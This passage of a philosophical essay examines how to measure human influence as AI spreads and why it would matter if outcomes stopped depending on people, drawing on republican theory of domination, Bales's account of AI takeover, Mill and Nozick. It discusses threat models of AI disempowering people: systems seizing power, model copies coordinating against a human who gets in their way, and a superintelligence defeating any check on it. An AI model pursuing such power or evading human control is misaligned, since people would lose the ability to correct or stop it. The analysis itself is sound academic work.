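In the second row, for example, the eleven coalitions are the bloc with each possible pair of people, plus all five people together. Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of the process as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, as in the last row of the table. A committee that required unanimity would also have only one minimal coalition, all five people, so the number of coalitions means little without the number of people in them.

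The table would be the same for a bloc that followed the human majority and so acted on what people want. Coalition measures record who can decide a matter, so they must be combined with evidence about how the AI systems decide. Moon and Boudreaux count agenda control as a separate way for people to lose influence, which would cover an AI system that had no votes but wrote every motion.

Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture:

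index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity.

Production is the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created, and selection is the share of decisions about distribution that people make. Participation measures how much people deal with one another rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI output with that of human culture. The index is a weighted average of the four scores, and citizens' assemblies would help to set the weights. With equal weights and scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, a country would have an index of 0.55. If production then fell to 0.4 while diversity rose to 0.7, the index would not change. Because the average can hide such a fall, Sahoo would have a sharp fall in any one score trigger a review.

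A harder problem is that the production and selection scores measure who does the work. The production score might fall when an AI system generates a film to one person's exact instructions, but it would rise when a novelist writes whatever an algorithm rewards. A recommendation system that quickly followed its users' changing tastes would count against human influence as much as one that ignored them.

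*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores civilization as a whole from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence. The score is only shorthand, and doesn't specify how influence is shared among people or which decisions they can still contest. It is also separate from the probability that people lose their influence permanently. A society could have a low score and still have a good chance of recovery, for example if its dictator is old and has no heir.

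Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of how much control an individual has lost. It should not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely, it should exclude luck, its values of zero and one should be meaningful, and it should be possible to calculate a loss from it. He rejects POWER, a measure AI researchers use, partly because a person who received rewards whatever they did would score highly on it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* is more open to such measures but similarly warns that somebody who holds a remote control for the universe without knowing what its buttons do is not particularly powerful.

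Other trackers measure things that are easier to observe. CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the wages people lose in job cuts that employers attribute to AI. *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's part in the economy, culture and society. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would compare the power of those who build and use AI, so it could show influence moving from some people to others but not away from people altogether.

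Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide on matters such as elections and weapons. A law could achieve this on paper by requiring an officer's signature for every drone strike. The officer would then belong to every minimal coalition, but would have no influence over the strikes if he signed whatever the system sent him.

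## Why it would matter if outcomes stopped depending on people

The fourth premise of the inputs reply is that it would be bad if outcomes stopped depending on people. For example, an officer who signs every strike order a machine sends him has no influence over the strikes. If the machine never made a mistake, it would be harder to say what he or anyone else had lost, but there are at least four reasons to believe the premise.

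Human influence over outcomes matters for safety, because outcomes may drift away from what people need once nothing corrects them. It also matters for security, because people who are well served but have no influence have no recourse if the service ends. Taking part in shaping a shared world may also be good in itself. And people who permanently lose their influence lose the chance to direct events in the future, even if they have never done so before.

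### Two worlds with the same goods

Imagine two worlds whose people are equally well fed, well housed and happy. In the responsive world, what people want affects much of what happens, although nobody steers the whole. In the fixed world, machines grow the food, build the houses and run the governments, and would do so in the same way whatever people wanted. Both worlds have plenty of parks, which everyone enjoys. If people came to prefer swimming pools, they would get pools in the responsive world and more parks in the fixed one. In Barry's terms, the people of the fixed world are lucky, because they happen to want what the machines provide.

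Anyone who thinks the fixed world is worse can't be objecting to poverty or misery, since both worlds have the same amount of each. A utilitarian who counts only happiness has to call the two worlds equally good.

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues for a similar view by describing an ordinary life. A typical worker does a job that someone very similar would otherwise do, buys goods in markets too large for one purchase to affect, and watches what an algorithm recommends. This person had no say in whether smartphones should exist. Yet most such people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families and hobbies. The essay grants that gradual disempowerment would be very bad for humanity considered as a single agent, but argues that a typical person has little reason to mind whether human or AI engineers design the algorithm.

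### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The two worlds in the example stay equally happy by assumption, but nothing guarantees this in real societies. Suppose the gap between what a society provides and what its people need moves up or down at random by one unit a year. If nothing corrects it, the typical gap after n years is √n units, which is 10 after a century and about 32 after a thousand years. If people's complaints, purchases and votes remove half of the gap each year before the next random move, the typical gap levels off at about 1.2 units. Competition might also push outcomes steadily in one direction, and then the uncorrected gap could reach 100 units in a century.

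Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss in an automated economy. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even get richer, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities, however rich the economy has become.

A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* would find it acceptable if humans received less than 1 per cent of world income but lived well, and expects something like this by default. The commenter objects that the paper defines disempowerment too vaguely to separate such cases from harmful ones. If the world economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, their total income would still be ten times what it is now.

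A relative loss can become an absolute one when people and machines bid for something that nobody can make more of, such as land. If both spent the same fraction of their income on land, people with 1 per cent of total income would get 1 per cent of the land. The world has roughly 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, and 1 per cent of that is 60 square metres, about the size of a small flat. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because hungry people would spend more of their income on land and better technology could grow more food on it. Still, people with ten times today's income could go hungry if other bidders had 99 times as much to spend as they did.

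Writers disagree about the English aristocracy as a test case. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud says that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when industry took off, yet as far as he knows they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* answers that their descendants are still richer than average and have modern medicine. Both could be true, but the descendants also live in a society that needs human workers, so they could always get a job.

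A machine that accurately measured people's health and contentment, and adjusted production to suit them, could also keep the gap small, so safety does not strictly require people to do the correcting. Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that well-aligned AI might do better than people, who are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

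If the two worlds stayed equally happy forever, safety would give no reason to prefer either, but nobody choosing between them could be sure of that. A cautious person would choose the responsive world unless there were good evidence that machines corrected errors more reliably than people.

### Good treatment without recourse

Suppose the fixed world stays good for a thousand years. Its people are still unprotected, like a householder with no fire insurance whose house happens never to burn down. If the food stopped coming, they would have nothing to fall back on, because they own nothing the machines need and their votes change nothing.

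Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and contrasts freedom with domination, think this matters even if no harm ever follows. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could sack workers for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers have latitude, but by republican standards they aren't free, because they speak only with the employer's permission.

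Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow argues that even a kind owner's pets are unfree. In his view, people would still be unfree under an AI system that asked what they wanted and took their answers into account, because power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it and ultimately stop it. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but a superintelligent system could defeat any attempt to check it, so people would depend on its benevolence, however reliable that was.

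The philosopher Morgan Luck replied to Sparrow that such a loss of freedom need not be bad. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he imagines an agent that would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. His reply depends on the agent's good character, so it gives little reassurance about an economy that no agent runs.

On the republican view, even if nothing ever goes wrong in the fixed world, it is worse than the responsive one. The responsive world would be only partly secure, since people in it may still find it hard to act together.

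### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and the fixed world involves only some of them. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), distinguishes three:

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power, meaning that something can illegitimately get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter or form friendships.
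- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that actively seize power, and asks when this would lead to each kind of disempowerment. He argues that one agent can gain the ability to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients become healthier. But an agent can't have power over others unless someone is subject to that power.

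Bales mostly sets aside the question of which kinds of disempowerment are bad, but he says that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. He also says that power used for selfish ends can still be domination when it happens to benefit the people under it, though one would have to weigh the harm against the benefit. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, he thinks it might be just for them to have most of the influence once they existed. He adds that this would not make it desirable to create them.

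Disenfranchisement best describes a process without a ruler, because it requires only that people lose influence, whoever or whatever gains it. Incapacitation can also happen without a ruler. Bales imagines many AI systems that each take a few resources, and compares them to a plague of locusts, which can strip an area of vegetation although no single locust eats much. He notes that many systems with modest goals could also disenfranchise people cumulatively, without any of them aiming to, but he leaves the details for other work.

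In the fixed world, people are completely disenfranchised but still live well. Bales describes a milder case in which people run Earth while AI systems build their own civilization in the rest of the galaxy. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* describes a future in which people have more than one planet but still only a tiny share of the universe. A billionth of the galaxies in the observable universe would be hundreds of galaxies, enough for trillions of people to live in abundance. But according to the essay, intense competition among AI systems could slowly take away whatever people had.

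### Whether an unsteered process can dominate

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is throwing him off his land. The tractor driver says that his orders come from the bank, that the bank gets its orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot. It is hard to say whether anyone dominates the farmer, and the same question arises about people in the fixed world.

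On Pettit's account, someone dominates a person's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will, by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it or threatening to do so. They need never use this power, but they must know they have it, because someone who has the means to interfere without knowing it is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. An economy that no one steers has no will or knowledge, so on this account it cannot dominate anyone, even if it harms them.

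Other philosophers think that social arrangements can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces this view to nineteenth-century critics of capitalism. A worker who owns no land or tools can turn down any particular boss but has to accept some boss, so they are unfree in an important way even before they take a job, when no particular person has power over them. On one reading of Karl Marx, market forces compel firms to make whatever is most profitable, and nobody can appeal against them. A firm that protests by selling a better product only strengthens the market. Some warehouses now use algorithms to assign work, cut hours and dismiss people, who typically have no way to contest these decisions.

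Rafeeq Hasan argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) that the institution of slavery dominates the slave, whereas most republicans would say the owner does. Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), thinks republicans are wrong to look only at the interaction between two people. A mugger briefly has someone at his mercy, but society does not support his power as it once supported a slaveholder's. Miikka Jaarte thinks a loose collection of investors who might move their money abroad can dominate a state that depends on them, even though no single investor or organized group has the power to interfere.

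Republicans usually answer that agents dominate through institutions, which give agents power but have none themselves. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* likewise denies power to structures such as a system of property rights, because they can't act intentionally. There is also a danger of defining domination too broadly. If every arrangement that limits people's choices dominated them, domination would be unavoidable in social life, and it would make little sense to call it an injustice.

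In the dialogue *Nobody to Shoot* (2012), Lukes and the political theorist Clarissa Hayward both reject the idea that power is only what agents consciously intend, but neither denies that people can act and make a difference. This seems right about the fixed world, at least at its beginning. People built the machines and could have built them differently, so there are people to blame, unlike with hail.

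The fixed world could meet Pettit's conditions for domination even without a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "latent teams", groups whose members are ready to act together but have not yet done so. For example, a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant can expect the diners and staff to join in throwing him out. Thousands of copies of one AI model might be able to coordinate just as easily against a human who got in their way. If they were agents and knew that they had this power, they would dominate people on Pettit's account, even if they had never used it.

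If the machines were not agents, republican theorists would need a term other than "domination" for the problem, but people would still lack security. Villagers living below a cracked dam have good reason to worry, whether its owner is malicious or it has no owner.

### Taking part

Some people would prefer a world where outcomes depend on them, even if a world with fixed outcomes were perfectly secure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could make lawmaking more democratic, for example by telling people about proposed laws that affect them. But it also says people might not accept AI systems fully replacing human participation, even if those systems reliably served their interests.

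John Stuart Mill gave one reason in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a good despot who saw everything and managed a nation's affairs perfectly. Mill thought people's minds would shrink under such a ruler, because their views on public matters would make no difference, and that they would stop caring about their country. This argument is mainly about the effects of participation. People with no influence over public affairs might still develop their minds through science, chess or raising children.

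Nozick's "experience machine" suggests that participation may matter apart from its effects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to actually do things. People in the fixed world still do real things, such as bringing up children and running football clubs, so the example supports the value of real activity but leaves open whether anyone needs to influence a whole economy.

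Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, so an AI system that replaces a person's judgements with its own may disempower that person, even if it is benevolent. At the extreme, people might become "substrates" through which AI lives. In the fixed world, people could still judge for themselves, but their conclusions about a good society would have no effect on the society they lived in.

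Taking part in shaping something seems to require that the participants could together have changed it, even if no one of them could have done so alone. A singer in a choir of eighty takes part in the concert, though the audience would hear no difference if she stayed silent. But she would probably feel cheated if she learned that the whole choir's microphones were off and the hall had been playing a recording. The machines of the fixed world could perhaps let people vote and work alongside them, but people together still could not change the outcomes. On this understanding, they have lost something valuable, even if they never find out.

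How much they have lost is harder to say. Many people with a vote don't use it, and few seem to feel their lives are much worse for it. But some people's most important projects are political. So participation may be a strong reason for an activist to prefer the responsive world, but a weak one for someone who mostly wants to be left alone.

### The chance to direct events later

People in the responsive world do not steer it, but they might learn to, perhaps by setting up better institutions or making a lasting agreement about the future. As Garfinkel noted, missing that chance is bad only if people would have used it well.

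Let p be the probability that people will one day direct events, and w the probability that they will do it well if they do it at all. If directing events well would add G to the value of the future and directing them badly would subtract L, then

value of the chance = p × [w × G − (1 − w) × L].

Suppose people have a 10% chance of changing the outcome. If they do change it, there is a 60% chance that they make it better by 100 units of value and a 40% chance that they make it worse by 100. The ability to change the outcome is then worth 2 units on average. If the chance of making it better is only 40%, that ability is worth −2, because people would be more likely to do harm, for example by making some tyranny permanent. So losing it matters most to those who are optimistic about what humanity would do with it.

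People who doubt that human influence improves outcomes may still want to keep it for a while if they are unsure. They could hand everything to machines later, but they could not take anything back once outcomes stopped depending on people. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, people could permanently lose their influence even while they survived and prospered. They can delegate decisions and keep their influence, as long as they can revise the arrangement. Waiting to hand over control also has risks, since people might die of diseases that better-run institutions would have cured.

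If the two worlds are equally happy for all time, the chance to direct events never makes anyone happier. That chance would then matter only to people who value humanity's ability to choose its future, whatever it chooses.

### Inputs that were coerced or harmful

Outcomes have often depended on people in terrible ways. The cotton economy of the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, and wars of conquest depended on conscripts. Some human wants are cruel, and footbinding lasted partly because parents wanted good marriages for their daughters. A critic can reasonably say that losing such inputs would be an improvement.

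The critic is right about forced labour. A cotton-picking machine could have freed people from the fields, and in that case they would have lost nothing by no longer being needed there. But whether it freed them would have depended on what else they had. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whose work the settlers did not need, were in a desperate position. People who escape forced labour gain most if their own wants start to count, perhaps through wages, land or a vote.

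The objection about cruel wants is harder to answer, because a society that ignored people's wants would ignore the cruel ones too. But people have also done much to end cruel practices. Enslaved people ended slavery in Saint-Domingue by revolting, and reformers persuaded Chinese families to stop binding their daughters' feet by forming associations whose members promised to let their sons marry women with natural feet. A process that no longer responded to people would not respond to its victims or to reformers. A machine with better values might not need reformers, but only if somebody had got those values right, and any mistake in them would last.

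This objection therefore shows that not every loss of human inputs is bad. But the inputs reply depends only on the narrower claim that it would be bad if outcomes stopped depending on what people want and judge, including which desires they judge to be cruel.

### An influence too small to notice

If one purchase or vote changes almost nothing, a typical person may lose little when their own purchases and votes stop affecting outcomes.

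One reply is that people can do together what none can do alone, and each benefits from it. For example, a resident of a large town is hardly safer because one stranger has had a measles vaccine, but would be in much more danger if nobody had. Likewise, a customer may have no noticeable influence over a supermarket and still benefit from its need to please customers in general.

A very small chance of making a difference can also be worth a lot when many people are affected. Suppose that a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and that the better government would be worth $500 to each of twenty million people. The expected benefit of the vote is

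(1/10,000,000) × 20,000,000 × $500 = $1,000.

The voter's share of this is a small fraction of a cent, so a selfish voter would hardly notice losing the vote. But the country would still lose, and people who care about their neighbours have reason to mind that.

Neither reply shows that an individual is worse off in the fixed world, where the supermarket is full and the government is good whatever people do. Someone who cared only about their own comfort, and was certain it would last, would have no reason to prefer the responsive world. The objection is much weaker in the real world, where people can't be certain their comfort will last and it may depend on what large groups can still do.

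### If machines have lives of their own

The last objection is that others besides the people in the two worlds might matter. If AI systems can have good lives, a future in which billions of them flourish could be excellent even if humans had little say in it. On this view, insisting on human influence looks like favouritism toward one's own species.

The objection depends on whether machines can have experiences. If they can't, a civilization of machines that did nothing for people would benefit nobody. If they can, that would not mean people should have no influence. An impartial person would want outcomes to respond to everyone whose life was at stake, human or not, and many groups can share influence, as they do in a parliament.

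An objector who cares about all minds equally also has reason to fear a process that nobody steers. Competition spread farming although it made many farmers less healthy, and competition among AI systems could spread whichever systems worked hardest, even if their lives were miserable. If outcomes stopped depending on what people wanted, they would not automatically start to depend on what was good for machines. The same process could threaten both people and any other minds in the economy, so the objector still has to ask what would keep that economy good for those minds.
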